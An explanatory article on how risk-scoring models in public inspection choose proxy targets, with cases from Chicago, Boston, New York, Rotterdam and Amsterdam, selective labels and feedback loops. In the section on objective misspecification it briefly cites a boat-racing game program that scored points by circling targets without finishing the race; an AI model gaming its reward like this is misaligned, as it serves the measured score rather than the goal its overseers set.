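# Proxy targets and feedback loops in public-sector inspection and risk-scoring models

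## Choosing whom to inspect with a risk score

In public-sector inspection, a risk score is a number that a statistical model assigns to a restaurant, building or benefit recipient. Agencies use it to decide where to send inspectors first. They turned to such scores because they have many more cases than inspectors. The City of Chicago's *Food Inspection Forecasting* reports that the city had about three dozen inspectors for more than 15,000 food establishments, or more than 400 each. Fire departments have ranked buildings in a similar way, and welfare offices, including Rotterdam's, have ranked benefit recipients.

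Each inspection programme exists to achieve some outcome, its *public goal*, such as fewer cases of food poisoning, fewer deaths in fires, or benefits that go to the people entitled to them. A model can seldom predict the public goal itself, because nobody records it case by case. Most people with food poisoning, for example, never report it, and those who do often cannot tell which meal caused it. The agency does keep a file of its inspectors' findings, so its analysts train the model to predict something in that file. The recorded quantity they choose is the model's *target*. A target that stands in for a public goal nobody measures directly is also a *proxy*.

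### From old inspection reports to a ranked list

Building a risk score begins with choosing a target to predict. In Chicago, the target was whether an inspection found at least one critical violation, a category that mostly concerns food kept at the wrong temperature.

Next, the analysts assemble the training data, with one row for each past inspection. Each row contains a *label*, which is the target's recorded value for that case (say, 1 for a violation and 0 for none), and *predictors*, which are facts the agency knew before the visit. Chicago's predictors included a restaurant's earlier violations, recent temperatures and nearby burglaries.

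Analysts then fit a model that relates the predictors to the labels. Logistic regression, a common and fairly simple model, gives each predictor a weight, adds up the weighted predictors, and converts the sum into a probability. The program adjusts the weights until the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. Analysts usually leave some inspections out of the fitting and check the model's probabilities against the labels from those inspections.

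To use the model, the agency enters current facts about every open case. A program computes a risk score for each case and sorts the list, and inspectors work through it from the highest score down. They record what they find, and those findings can serve as labels the next time someone fits the model.

The public goal affects this procedure only through the choice of target. Every later step, including the check on held-back inspections, refers only to the target. The ranking's effect also depends on whether the agency uses the list to order its visits or to ration them. If every restaurant gets its visit within the year, the ranking changes only the dates, and Data-Smart City Solutions' *Delivering Faster Results with Food Inspection Forecasting* describes Chicago's pilot as finding violations sooner, not finding more of them. If inspectors reach only the top fifth of the list, the ranking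 determines which restaurants get no visit.

### A town where the hit rate triples

An invented town has 1,000 restaurants and enough inspectors for 200 visits a year. Its public goal is to reduce food poisoning. Inspectors can find two kinds of fault. Worn fittings, such as cracked tiles, break the rules but make nobody ill. A fridge that runs too warm makes four diners ill over the year unless an inspector has it repaired. The inspection form has a single box, "violation", for both faults, and that box is the risk model's target. No restaurant has both faults, and the town starts each year in the same condition.

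Two hundred of the restaurants are in old buildings. Of these, 110 have worn fittings and 10 have a warm fridge, so 60 percent are in violation. Of the 800 in newer buildings, 40 have worn fittings and 40 have a warm fridge, so 10 percent are in violation. The *base rate*, the share of all cases, inspected or not, with a violation, is therefore 200 in 1,000, or 20 percent. Warm fridges are equally common in old and newer buildings, at 5 percent.

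In the first year, the town chooses its inspections at random, and the sample happens to match the town's mix of buildings exactly, with 40 old buildings and 160 newer ones. Inspectors record 40 violations, so their *hit rate*, the share of inspections that record a violation, is 20 percent. This equals the base rate. A *random inspection* is useful because the hit rate of such inspections equals the base rate on average. Ten of the violations are warm fridges, and the repairs prevent 40 people from getting ill.

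The analysts train a model on these labels. It gives every old building a score of 0.6 and every newer one 0.1, which are exactly the true violation rates. In the second year, inspectors visit the 200 old buildings and record 120 violations, so the hit rate triples. But they still find ten warm fridges, and 160 people still fall ill.

The town could have done better. Suppose it has a record of each fridge's age, and the 200 restaurants with the oldest fridges, spread evenly over old and newer buildings, have 30 of the 50 warm fridges. If the form had included a separate box for warm fridges, the town could have trained a model on that box and would have sent inspectors to those 200 restaurants. Adding fridge age to the original model would have changed nothing, because every old building would still rank above every newer one.

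| How the town picks its 200 visits | Violations recorded | Hit rate | Warm fridges repaired | Illnesses prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By lot | 40 | 20% | 10 | 40 |
| Model with any violation as its target | 120 | 60% | 10 | 40 |
| Model with a warm fridge as its target | 60 | 30% | 30 | 120 |

A manager who judged the two models by their hit rates would pick the worse one. The figures show only that this can happen. How closely violations track illness in practice has to be measured, and a target based on food temperature, like Chicago's, may well track illness better than one that also counts cracked tiles.

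After the second year, the town's records hold 200 new labels, all from old buildings. Anyone who mistook the hit rate for the base rate would conclude that 600 of the town's restaurants were in violation, three times the true number. Labels that exist only for the cases someone chose to inspect are called *selective labels*. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a paper on predicting heart trouble from electrocardiograms, traces the formal treatment in machine learning to Lakkaraju and colleagues in 2017. It also links the problem to verification bias, an older concept in medicine that Begg and Greenes described in 1983. Estimates of a test's accuracy are biased when doctors establish the true diagnosis only in patients they have picked for a definitive examination. A literature review in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) found the same problem in child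 welfare, urban policy and financial auditing, among other fields.

If the town trains its next model on the second year's labels, it creates a *feedback loop*, in which a model's selections shape its later training data. Forty warm fridges are in newer buildings, and no visit there produces a label that could correct the ranking. Whether such a loop stabilizes or reinforces itself depends on how labels accumulate.

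### Rewarding A, hoping for B

Management scholars and economists knew the general pattern long before anyone ranked restaurants by computer. Steven Kerr's article *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B* (1975) gives examples of organisations that reward one thing while wanting another. Universities hope for good teaching but reward publications. Orphanages exist to place children in good homes, but a director whose budget and standing grow with the number of children enrolled has a reason to make adoption difficult. Kerr wrote about people who respond to incentives. In the invented town, nobody changes their behaviour, yet the ranking alone makes the hit rate diverge from the public goal.

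Goodhart's law, which dates from the same year, is closer to the statistical case. In the early 1970s central banks, including Britain's, began to steer by whichever measure of the money supply had shown the steadiest relation to national income, and hence to inflation. By 1975 many of these relations had broken down, most severely for the measures the banks had chosen as targets. The economist Charles Goodhart remarked at a conference in Sydney that an observed regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls this a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation. The remark's usual printed source is Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, an essay on Britain's troubled monetary policy after 1971. In 1997 Marilyn Strathern wrote the version most people now quote: "When a measure becomes a target,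 it ceases to be a good measure".

In the invented town's first year, one recorded violation in four was a warm fridge, so violations found and illnesses prevented were equal, at 40 each. An official who relied on that ratio would have expected finding 120 violations in the second year to prevent 120 illnesses. It prevented 40, because in the old buildings only one violation in twelve was a warm fridge. The ratio broke down even though nobody cheated. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several ways in which pressure on a metric can become useless or harmful.

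Risk scores can also go wrong because people game them. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) models people who know a prediction formula and can alter its inputs at a cost. If the cost rises with the square of the alteration, each person shifts a predictor in proportion to its weight in the formula, and the resulting prediction error is proportional to the sum of the squared weights. In the model, the training data are clean and the target is correct, so the predictions go wrong only because people respond to the formula. Gaming is therefore a different fault from a badly chosen target, though the same system can easily have both.

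### A misspecified objective and other faults

*Objective misspecification* is a mismatch between what people build a system to optimise and what they, or the public, want from it. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) uses a standard example from AI research, a boat-racing video game in which OpenAI's researchers rewarded a program for points. The program ran up a high score by circling the targets without ever finishing the race. The paper compares the reward to a contract. Neither can cover every contingency, for similar reasons: the drafters do not think of everything, more drafting costs money, and nobody can observe or verify some of what matters. The last reason applies to an inspection agency, which cannot record the illnesses it prevents.

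Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecification is "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". They add that a worker, unlike a machine, can rely on law and custom to supply the terms that a contract leaves out. For example, a worker paid by the box to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase in the way. Similarly, an inspector sent to look for violations might stay longer in a kitchen where the cook is plainly ill. A list sorted by risk score does not include these unstated terms, so any correction has to come from the people and institutions around it.

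*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) makes much the same point about systems that predict what individuals will do. It calls the problem target-construct mismatch and argues that some mismatch will nearly always remain. It adds that an agency's goals may differ from the public's. For example, the police may want to issue as many speeding tickets as possible while society wants safer roads, in which case a model that predicts tickets would serve its designers' goal rather than the public's.

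If nearly every model has some mismatch, finding one is not enough reason to reject a particular model. The judgment should depend on the size of the mismatch and its consequences, which can be assessed only by separating it from other faults that need different remedies. The invented town's model has none of these other faults.

Low accuracy means that the scores predict the target badly. Wang and colleagues recount that the health-software company Epic claimed an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 for a model that predicts sepsis, but a later study measured 0.63. (The AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.) Better predictors may fix low accuracy, but they would not help in the town, where the scores are already correct.

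Errors in the data are labels or predictors that misstate the facts, as when an inspector enters the wrong address or passes a kitchen without opening the fridge. The remedy is a more accurate record of the same target. Selective labels are a different problem, because each label may be true while the collection is unrepresentative, and *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) therefore treats them separately. A town that added a box for warm fridges to its inspection form would still have labels only from the kitchens its inspectors had entered.

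An accurate model becomes outdated when conditions change. If the owners of the old buildings renovate, 0.6 is too high, and the analysts should retrain the model. Moving a model to a new place can also make it inaccurate. The Public Safety Assessment is a tool for deciding who stays in jail before trial. In some American jurisdictions that use it, the rate of violent reoffending is less than a tenth of the rate in its training data. According to Wang and colleagues, the tool's thresholds lead courts there to detain too many people.

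Misuse concerns what people do with a score. If a model was designed only to prioritize visits, a department that closed restaurants based on their scores, without visiting them, would be misusing it even if the model's target was well chosen.

If a model predicted its target perfectly from accurate, current records, and the agency used the scores as intended, any remaining shortfall would come from the target or from the visit itself, which may not change anything. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) stress the second possibility in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*. They place the model within a chain used by programme evaluators, which runs from an agency's resources through its activities to its short-term results and final goals, and they observe that accurate models sometimes fail to improve outcomes at all. They also consider what the agency would do without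 the model. Even a misspecified model can be the better option, because the fixed rules or staff discretion it replaced may have served the public goal less well.

Ordinary testing is a poor way to find a wrong target. In *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, Coston (2026) points out that an evaluation against the proxy can approve an algorithm that predicts the proxy accurately but is invalid for its purpose. In one of Coston's cases, the UK's Department for Work and Pensions wanted to flag fraudulent benefit claims and used any inaccuracy in a claim, including honest mistakes, as the proxy for fraud. A model evaluated this way gets full credit for catching honest mistakes. Coston proposes a statistical test of whether a model predicts the permitted outcomes better than an outcome it should not predict. The test needs no data on the unobserved goal, which is an advantage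 here, but someone has to name the suspect outcome beforehand, and a model that passes may still be predicting some other unintended outcome.

### The kinds of evidence

There are six main kinds of evidence about deployed systems. Design documents, such as published code and an agency's technical notes, show which target the designers chose and sometimes why. Theory shows what follows from stated assumptions, for instance that labels come only from inspected cases, but not whether those assumptions hold at a given agency. In a re-analysis, outsiders reanalyze an agency's data or rerun its code and can catch mistakes in its claims, though they are still limited by its selective labels. A field trial uses the model in real inspections and compares the results, most often hit rates, with those of the older procedure. Random inspections provide an estimate of the base rate and some idea of what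 the model's selections miss, but require many visits to places where nothing is wrong. In an official audit, a public body with a mandate to review the agency, such as an inspector general or a court of audit, can examine internal files that outsiders rarely see, but its mandate may not cover whether the target was the right one.

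## What the deployed models were built to predict

Risk models in Chicago, Boston, New York, Rotterdam and Amsterdam were built to predict findings, events or staff decisions. What each of these labels leaves out depends largely on who creates it. A *finding* is something an inspector must see and record, such as a critical violation. An *event*, such as a fire, becomes known whether or not anyone has inspected the building. A *staff decision* is an official's judgment about a case, such as that a benefit was unlawful or that an application should be investigated.

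### Findings, events and staff decisions

Chicago's model predicts whether an inspector will find at least one critical violation. The City of Chicago describes critical violations as the ones most likely to start or spread foodborne illness, so the target is at least plausibly linked to the public goal. A single one means the restaurant fails and must fix the fault. But the label is 1 only if an inspector arrives while the fault is present, notices it and classes it as critical. The city's analysts evidently thought inspectors differed in this, since they included the assigned inspector among their predictors. The label also doesn't distinguish between a kitchen with one critical violation and a kitchen with five.

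Boston counted violations instead. *Crowdsourcing City Government* (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, 2016) describes a public contest to predict the results of the city's restaurant inspections from Yelp reviews. The organisers gave a minor violation one point, a major one two points and a severe one five, and the target was each restaurant's total. These weights had to be chosen, and Glaeser and colleagues warn that an algorithm will not make the implicit trade-offs a policymaker would. In the six weeks of inspections that decided the contest, inspectors recorded 1,593 minor, 153 major and 341 severe violations, so minor violations made up 44 percent of the points. If a severe violation had been worth 20 points, the minor share would have been 18 percent, and a different algorithm might have won.

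The New York fire department's model predicts fires. Fires normally enter the records through emergency calls, so even buildings that were never inspected have labels, which largely removes the problem of selective labels. However, the label does not distinguish safe buildings from dangerous ones that have not yet had a fire. The record of a fire also does not show whether an inspection could have prevented it. An inspecting officer can order the owner to clear a blocked exit but can do little about a tenant who smokes in bed.

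Rotterdam's welfare model, in use from January 2017 to February 2022, predicted a staff decision. According to the Municipality of Rotterdam's *Re-examining benefit recipients*, an entry in the Dutch public algorithm register, an income consultant investigated each selected person and determined whether the benefit was lawful. The model's score ran from 0, a high chance of lawfulness, to 1, a high chance of unlawfulness. A benefit was unlawful if it did not match the recipient's actual situation. This definition appears to cover honest mistakes as well as fraud, and a yes-or-no label omits the sum involved. Amsterdam's model for new welfare applications predicted whether an application was worth investigating. Such a target reproduces staff suspicions and leaves out errors that nobody suspected.

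Staff decisions can also change even when the people they concern have not. New York City's child welfare agency uses a model to choose about 3,000 of some 50,000 investigations a year for an internal quality review. The model predicts whether an allegation of physical or sexual abuse will be substantiated within 24 months, and substantiation is an official's conclusion. The agency has retrained the model, partly because changes in policy and practice had altered the data, according to *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026), the yearly register from the city's Office of Technology & Innovation.

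| System | Public goal | Target | Who creates the label | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago food | Less foodborne illness | At least one critical violation | Food inspector | Faults absent or unnoticed on the day; the number of critical violations |
| Boston food | Less foodborne illness | Points for minor (1), major (2) and severe (5) violations | Food inspector | Differences in danger that the weights do not match |
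| New York fire | Fewer deaths and injuries in fires | A structural fire; separately, a civilian injury or death | Fire and ambulance services, through their incident records | Dangerous buildings that have not burned; whether a visit could have helped |
| New York illegal conversions | Fewer deaths in fires and collapses | Past fires or past violations (accounts differ), with vacate orders as the measure of success | Fire service or building inspector | Homes that inspectors could not enter |
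| Rotterdam welfare | Benefits that match entitlement | Benefit judged unlawful | Income consultant | Whether the error was deliberate, and how large it was |
| Amsterdam welfare | Benefits that match entitlement | Application judged worth investigating | Municipal staff | Errors that staff did not suspect |

### New York's fire scores, from FireCast to ALARM

The fire department's system grew out of a 2007 fire in the Deutsche Bank building, in which two firefighters died. A review recommended ranking inspections by the risk of a fire or other threat to life. Jeffrey Roth, then an assistant commissioner, described the resulting system to Tarleton in *The Analytics of Fire*, a 2014 interview. The department is responsible for inspecting about 330,000 buildings, which include everything except one- and two-family homes. Each fire company must spend nine hours a week on inspections, emergencies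 permitting. Together the companies reach about a tenth of the buildings in a year, so a building with a low rank can go years without a visit.

The Risk-Based Inspection System, or RBIS, gives each fire company its list of buildings, originally ranked by an algorithm named FireCast. Roth dated the citywide launch of RBIS to March 2013, while the trade publication GCN put it in May. FireCast 2.0 followed soon after and used 13 factors, including a building's age, use and earlier fires, to score how likely the building was to have a fire. For version 3.0, Roth's team examined close to 7,500 factors and kept just under 1,000, including noise and rodent complaints, but the target stayed the same. Government Technology's *New York City Fights Fire with Data* reports that a staff shortage then delayed version 3.0 and slowed the simulations meant to test its accuracy.

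Smithsonian magazine reported that more than 16 percent of the city's fires since the introduction of FireCast 2.0 had broken out in buildings the fire department had inspected in the previous 90 days. The department took this as a sign that the right buildings had reached the top of the list. Companies would inspect about 2.5 percent of buildings in 90 days at Roth's rate of a tenth a year, or about 4 percent by GCN's figures of 50,000 out of 300,000 a year. Fires were therefore several times as common in recently inspected buildings as they would have been if the buildings had been picked at random, so the inspections did go to buildings that tend to burn. But the 16 percent figure cannot measure success against the public goal, because it would have been lower if the inspections had prevented more fires. Officials also cited the benefit that crews returning to fight a fire already knew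 the building's layout.

By 2024 the department was also predicting harm. Kevin Woods, testifying for the department at a city council hearing, described separate models for the probability of a major fire and for the probability that somebody would die or be seriously injured if one broke out. The transcript, citymeetings.nyc's *How do the FDNY and HPD collaborate to prioritize building inspections?*, misspells RBIS as "Rivas". Woods said that more than 350 fire companies see the ranking on their computers and that it is updated every month. The city's housing department had supplied about five million entries in 350 categories, but the fire department was wary of adding them because they might compromise its existing system. The fire department inspects whole buildings, whereas many housing records concern single apartments.

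The register describes the current model, ALARM (A Learning Approach to Risk Modeling), which the department first used in November 2019. One part applies machine learning to incident records, housing characteristics and calls to 311, the city's line for complaints and enquiries, to estimate the probability of a structural fire. The other computes a risk ratio for civilian injury or death from building characteristics, incident data and nearby felony crimes. The department combines the two into a score from one (highest risk) to nine (lowest). Among buildings with the same score, those with more residents come first. Every month the team retrains the models on five years of incidents, holding back 1 percent of the data from the fire model and 20 percent from the injury model.

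Adding the second part brings the target much closer to the public goal. Suppose that one building has a 4 percent chance of a fire in a year and a 1 in 200 chance that a fire there hurts somebody, while another has a 1 percent chance of a fire and a 1 in 10 chance that it hurts somebody. A model that predicts only fires rates the first building as four times as risky. Multiplying the two chances makes the second five times as dangerous. How far ALARM corrects the ranking depends on how it combines its two parts, and the register doesn't include the formula. The injury model also counts only civilians, even though the system began after two firefighters died.

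### Vacate orders and the search for illegal apartments

In the spring of 2011, two fires in illegally subdivided buildings in the Bronx and Brooklyn killed five people. New York City had about 200 building inspectors and was receiving 20,000 to 25,000 complaints a year about illegal conversions, which are homes subdivided or added without permission. Michael Flowers, who ran the mayor's analytics team, gave those figures in a 2012 interview with the technology publisher O'Reilly. His team built a filter to pick out complaints about the most dangerous buildings.

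The filter's public goal was to reduce deaths in fires and building collapses. Flowers explains in *Beyond Open Data*, a chapter of *Beyond Transparency*, that these deaths are so rare that even New York has too few to show whether a programme is working. The team therefore judged the filter by vacate orders, which require people to leave all or part of a building. Inspectors issue them when conditions endanger life, so Flowers treated them as a leading indicator of a catastrophe. He expected the filter to find the worst conversions sooner, not to increase the total number found. If an inspector reaches a dangerous home three days after a complaint instead of thirty, its residents are at risk for 27 fewer days. The team added up these reductions as "fire-risk days".

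Flowers gave two accounts of what the filter predicted. In the O'Reilly interview, analysts combined data from about 19 agencies on the city's 900,000 buildings, compared them with five years of structural fires, and sent inspectors urgently to the 5 percent of complaints with the highest fire risk. In *Beyond Open Data*, analysts used past illegal-conversion violations to predict whether a complaint would prove founded. The mayor's original announcement fits the first account, since it referred to four measures historically associated with dangerous fires, according to The Habitat Group's *Bloomberg Unveils New Approach to Target Illegal Conversions* (2011). The property site CityRealty, relaying a New York Times article, listed construction before 1938, foreclosure and a location with a history of dangerous fires among the risk factors. Vacate orders were a partly independent check on the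 filter if analysts fitted it to fires, but if they fitted it to violations, the check used nearly the same quantity as the training.

The best-known result is a rise in the hit rate. Flowers told O'Reilly that inspectors had historically issued a vacate order on 13 percent of their visits and now did so on 70 to 80 percent of the visits the filter recommended, which he called a fivefold return on their time. The earlier rate is uncertain. *Beyond Open Data* puts the share of seriously dangerous cases among complaints at 8 percent, and the mayor's office gave a citywide average of 3 percent. Different denominators could explain these gaps. In fiscal 2008, building inspectors in Queens issued vacate orders for 655 properties, according to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the Queens Quality of Life Unit*. That is about 8 percent of the properties with complaints and about 13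 percent of those the inspectors managed to enter. The trial behind the mayor's announcement was very small. From 225 complaints, the city picked 16 high-risk apartments and vacated six, a hit rate of "about 40 percent". One more vacate order would have raised that rate by six points.

A larger difficulty is that the city ranked the complaints and, at the same time, began sending firefighters along with the building inspectors to the high-risk addresses. CityRealty reports that the joint teams got into 93 percent of apartments in the trial, up from about half before. Inspectors have to get inside an apartment before they can order it vacated. If homes that had kept inspectors out were no worse than the others, better access alone would have raised a 13 percent hit rate to about 24 percent, and the ranking would account for most of the rise. But Buildings Department officials told auditors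 that owners of illegal conversions were especially vigilant about keeping inspectors out, so access may account for more of the rise than this estimate suggests.

The New York City Comptroller's *Follow-up Audit Report on the Queens Quality of Life Unit* (2013) suggests how much this could matter. In fiscal 2011, which ended just as the new programme began, inspectors in Queens failed to enter 5,577 of the 6,994 properties with complaints. The department issued 912 vacate orders that year. If all were in Queens and each was for a different property, inspectors ordered 64 percent of the properties they entered to be fully or partly vacated. If Queens accounted for 71 percent of the orders, its share of the citywide total in 2012, the figure was 46 percent. Both estimates are rough, and the same calculation for fiscal 2008 gives only 13 percent. Still, inspectors who got inside may have been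 issuing orders about half the time before any filter existed, so a comparison that does not hold access constant is weak evidence about the score.

The later totals are consistent with a real effect. *Number of Illegally Converted Apartments Busted by City Plummets Since 2012* (Honan, 2016) reports 1,032 vacate orders in 2012 and gives figures that add up to roughly 18,100 complaints that year. If the filter flagged 5 percent of those complaints and 70 to 80 percent of the flagged ones led to an order, they produced between 630 and 725 orders, or about two-thirds of the total. Only about 2 percent of the remaining complaints would then have led to an order. Better access can hardly explain a gap that wide, unless owners almost always kept ordinary inspectors out. Flowers also told O'Reilly that the flagged buildings were 15 to 17 times as likely as others to have a fire that injured or killed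 a firefighter. That measure is closer to the public goal than any count of orders, though the result is less impressive if analysts had fitted the filter to fires. The filter probably did pick out worse buildings, but the "fivefold" figure doesn't measure how much worse they were.

### The case for a proxy, and the case against

One practical argument for proxies is that agencies already have data on them. Boston had records of 34,879 restaurant inspections to give its contestants, and Chicago had nearly 100,000. Most food poisoning, however, goes unreported, and deadly fires in illegal conversions were too rare to train or test a model on. Inspectors also record findings on the day of the visit, so an agency can discover within weeks that a ranking is failing, whereas a change in the number of deaths might take a decade to detect.

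Violations and vacate orders also have a legal basis. An inspector who finds a violation can require a repair or order a room vacated, and the owner can contest the decision under a written code. A model that predicted illness directly might send inspectors to restaurants where they could not lawfully order anything. The law also limits how the Buildings Department can act on a score. To enter a home against the owner's wishes, the department needs a court warrant, which requires evidence such as extra doorbells, mailboxes or utility meters. In fiscal 2011 it obtained 80 such warrants in Queens and carried out 76, and the owners of all but one of those properties received violations.

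There is also an organisational reason, which Flowers states openly. His team ruled out any project that required new training or procedures for front-line staff, and discouraged even new forms. It used whatever data the agencies already collected, because asking them to collect anything else could become a political problem. This policy probably explains why the filter reached inspectors at all, but it also rules out the remedy that would have worked in the invented town, a separate box on the form for the fault that makes people ill.

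However, a finding reflects the inspectors and their instructions as well as the building. The Buildings Department's vacate orders fell from 1,032 in 2012 to 630 in 2015. Honan reports that a spokesman attributed the fall to the departure of veteran inspectors and a policy of ordering people out only as a last resort. Anyone who used the orders as labels would have recorded a 39 percent drop in danger, even if illegal apartments were as dangerous as before. An order also does not guarantee that the danger has been removed. Procedure required inspectors to return within about 30 days, but when the Comptroller's auditors sampled ten properties under full vacate orders, they found that inspectors had done so at only one. The average wait at the other nine was 275 days.

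Missing findings are just as serious. Flowers's argument that the filter changed only the timing assumed that inspectors would eventually find every reported illegal conversion, but they never entered four-fifths of the properties in the Queens figures. The news site City Limits reported that the Bronx building where three people died in April 2011 had been the subject of several complaints, but inspectors could not get into the apartments. The city normally closed such cases after two failed attempts, so one of the buildings that prompted the effort had produced no finding for a model to learn from.

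A filter for complaints also misses any home that nobody reports. Computerwoche's *How Big Data Save Lives in New York City* quotes Flowers complaining that the city was sending inspectors "where the complaints are instead of where the conditions are", and reports that complaints clustered in lower Manhattan while the illegal conversions were mostly in Brooklyn, Queens and the Bronx. Honan's figures do not support the claim about lower Manhattan, since they show 1,023 complaints from Manhattan in 2012 and 8,889 from Queens. In 2025 the New York City Comptroller's *Audit of the New York City Department of Buildings' Enforcement* found that the department still relied almost exclusively on 311 complaints.

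On balance, a proxy is defensible where the public goal is too rare or too poorly recorded to predict, as with food poisoning. It is harder to defend for fire, because New York already held years of incident records and had shown with FireCast that it could build a target from them. It is hardest to defend where an agency also judges itself by the proxy and never checks the proxy's link to the goal. Comparing flagged buildings with firefighters' injuries, as Flowers did, takes few resources and can be repeated every year.

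### From a ranked list to a visit

The documents describe how staff used the scores in much less detail than what the models predicted. Flowers wrote that building inspectors could still read the complaints and reorder the list as they saw fit, but gave no figure for how often they did. According to Rotterdam's register entry, the city's rule was to invite the people with the highest scores unless it had investigated them recently. The entry adds that consultants conducted every investigation in the same way, regardless of how the city had selected the person. A register entry cannot establish whether consultants investigated more thoroughly when they knew a person had a high score.

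New York's register also has gaps that are hard to interpret. The Buildings Department reported no algorithmic tools for 2025. It may have abandoned the filter for illegal conversions, or it may think the filter falls outside the legal definition, which covers only tools that help make decisions with a material effect on the public. City & State (2026) reports that critics call the list imperfect.

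For fire inspections, the register lists ALARM as "informative" and as used daily. Woods testified that a high-ranking building goes to the top of a company's queue, but companies also have to handle complaints and mandatory inspections. The department's published indicator is the number of risk-based inspections completed, which fell by 3 percent in fiscal 2024, according to the City of New York. It counts each visit equally, whether the building has a score of one or nine. The City of New York's public data set, *Risk Based Inspections (RBIS)*, contains the dates and locations of visits. To find out whether companies followed the ranking, a researcher would also need each building's score on the day of the visit, and those scores change every month.

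## How inspection results feed back into a model's training data

In the invented town, the ranking affected later labels only by determining which restaurants inspectors visited. A real ranking can also affect how closely inspectors look and what is left to find afterwards. Some agencies retrain their models often enough for these effects to build on one another. Rotterdam retrained every year, and New York's fire department retrains every month.

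### What a model can learn from inspected cases

Let Y equal 1 if a restaurant is in violation and 0 if it is not, and let X stand for the facts the agency has on file before any visit. To rank all its restaurants, the agency needs

P(Y = 1 | X),

the probability of a violation among all restaurants with the same recorded facts. But it has labels only for the restaurants it inspected, so a model trained on them estimates

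P(Y = 1 | X, inspected),

the probability among those restaurants with the same facts that somebody chose to visit.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) expresses the recorded label as Z times the true label, where Z is 1 if a case was inspected and 0 if not. A restaurant that nobody visited therefore has the same recorded label, 0, as a restaurant that passed. Analysts who leave those zeros in the training data train the model to treat unvisited restaurants as clean.

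Leaving out the unvisited restaurants is enough only under certain conditions, for example when an agency chooses its visits purely by risk score. The score depends only on X, so among restaurants with the same X, the visited ones are no worse than the others, and the two probabilities are equal. But the training data contains no evidence about restaurants whose X never leads to a visit, like those in the newer buildings in the invented town's second year.

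Inspection results mislead a model more when inspectors choose sites based on something missing from the file. Suppose 100 restaurants look identical on paper and 20 of them are in violation. An inspector visits the 20 that smell bad from the street and finds 12 violations. The model learns a violation rate of 60 percent, when the true rate is 20 percent. If the agency then inspects the other 80, it will find violations in only 10 percent. *The Selective Labels Problem*, a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues, uses the example of bail. A court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases that defendant, and the judge may have noticed things in the courtroom that aren't in any database.

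*A Cautionary Tail* (Casey, Wilson and Yokum, 2018) describes a model built for Washington, D.C., and tested in the field, to find rat burrows that nobody had reported. Its labels came from inspections that residents had requested through 311, and fewer than 30 percent of the city's blocks had produced a request in two years. The team knew that some residents are more willing to call than others, so it excluded every predictor based on past requests and used features such as building age, parks and sewer grates. But the labels still came only from blocks where somebody had called.

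The model did well on new requests in autumn 2017. Inspectors found burrows at 56 percent of the locations with scores between 0.5 and 0.6, and at 74 percent of those with scores between 0.8 and 0.9. During the same weeks, the city also inspected 100 locations that the team had picked by score, whether or not anyone had complained. Among these, inspectors found burrows at 48 percent of the locations in the lower band and 46 percent of those in the higher band.

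The team had planned for about 25 inspections in each of four bands, so chance alone could shift the difference between two bands by more than 25 points. The field test therefore doesn't prove that the scores were useless outside the complaint system. The low rate in the top band is harder to attribute to luck. Different staff did the field inspections, which could also have affected the results. At 25 locations that both teams visited, the usual pest controllers found burrows at 16 and the field inspectors at 14, but they agreed on only 11 of them. Such disagreement would make any real relation between scores and rats harder to detect, although the similar totals suggest that the field inspectors didn't miss many more burrows than the pest controllers.

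### Selection, measurement and prevention

A ranking can influence later labels through three loops. In the *selection loop*, only the chosen cases yield labels, so a low-ranked case stays low because no one gathers evidence about it. In the *measurement loop*, an inspector who knows a case was prioritized looks harder and finds more, which raises the scores of similar cases. In the *prevention loop*, a successful inspection prevents the event that would have confirmed the score, so the case looks safer than it would have without the visit.

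Restaurant inspections in Florida show how much a label can depend on the inspector's attention. In *A Tale of Repetition*, Jin and Lee (2014) found that inspectors new to a restaurant reported 27 percent more violations than inspectors who had been there before. They attribute part of the gap to closer attention on a first visit, and part to restaurants having adapted to the previous inspector's concerns. In *Inspection Technology, Detection, and Compliance*, they found that inspectors detected 11 percent more violations after the state gave them a handheld device listing 1,000 things to check. Neither study concerns risk scores, so any estimate of the measurement loop's size in scored inspections is a guess. If a flag raised the chance of recording a violation by 27 percent, a group of restaurants with a true rate of 10 percent would appear to have a rate of 12.7 percent, higher than that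 of an unflagged group with a true rate of 12 percent.

The prevention loop works in the opposite direction. Suppose that, without a visit, 4 percent of a city's warehouses and 3 percent of its hotels would have a fire in a year, that a visit halves the risk, and that fire crews have time for only one of these equally large groups. In the first year they visit the warehouses, and 2 percent of the warehouses and 3 percent of the hotels have fires. A model trained on that year ranks the hotels first, so the crews go there next. Hotel fires fall to 1.5 percent, warehouse fires return to 4 percent, and a model trained on the second year ranks the warehouses first again. The crews would prevent more fires by visiting the warehouses every year, but the fire records don't include the fires that visits prevented. Training on several years at once, as New York does, would reduce these swings but still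 understate the risk of whichever group the crews had visited more.

Jabri (2023), in *Algorithmic Policing*, found signs of both effects in one American jurisdiction of more than a million people. Its police used PredPol, which predicts crime from the type, place and time of past crimes and marks 500-by-500-foot squares for extra patrols each shift. In November 2019 the department added two kinds of burglary to the program's inputs, which changed the squares officers received. The program kept computing the old set in the background, so Jabri could compare the squares officers saw with those they would have seen without the change.

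Putting a square on the map reduced serious property and violent crime by about 3 incidents per 1,000 squares per shift, or roughly 30 percent. Recorded traffic incidents appeared to rise, though that estimate was marginally significant. The likely reason is that a traffic offence is usually recorded only if an officer sees it, whereas burglary victims call the police anyway. Jabri had no data on where patrol cars went, so these are the effects of putting a square on the map, which may differ from the effects of patrolling it.

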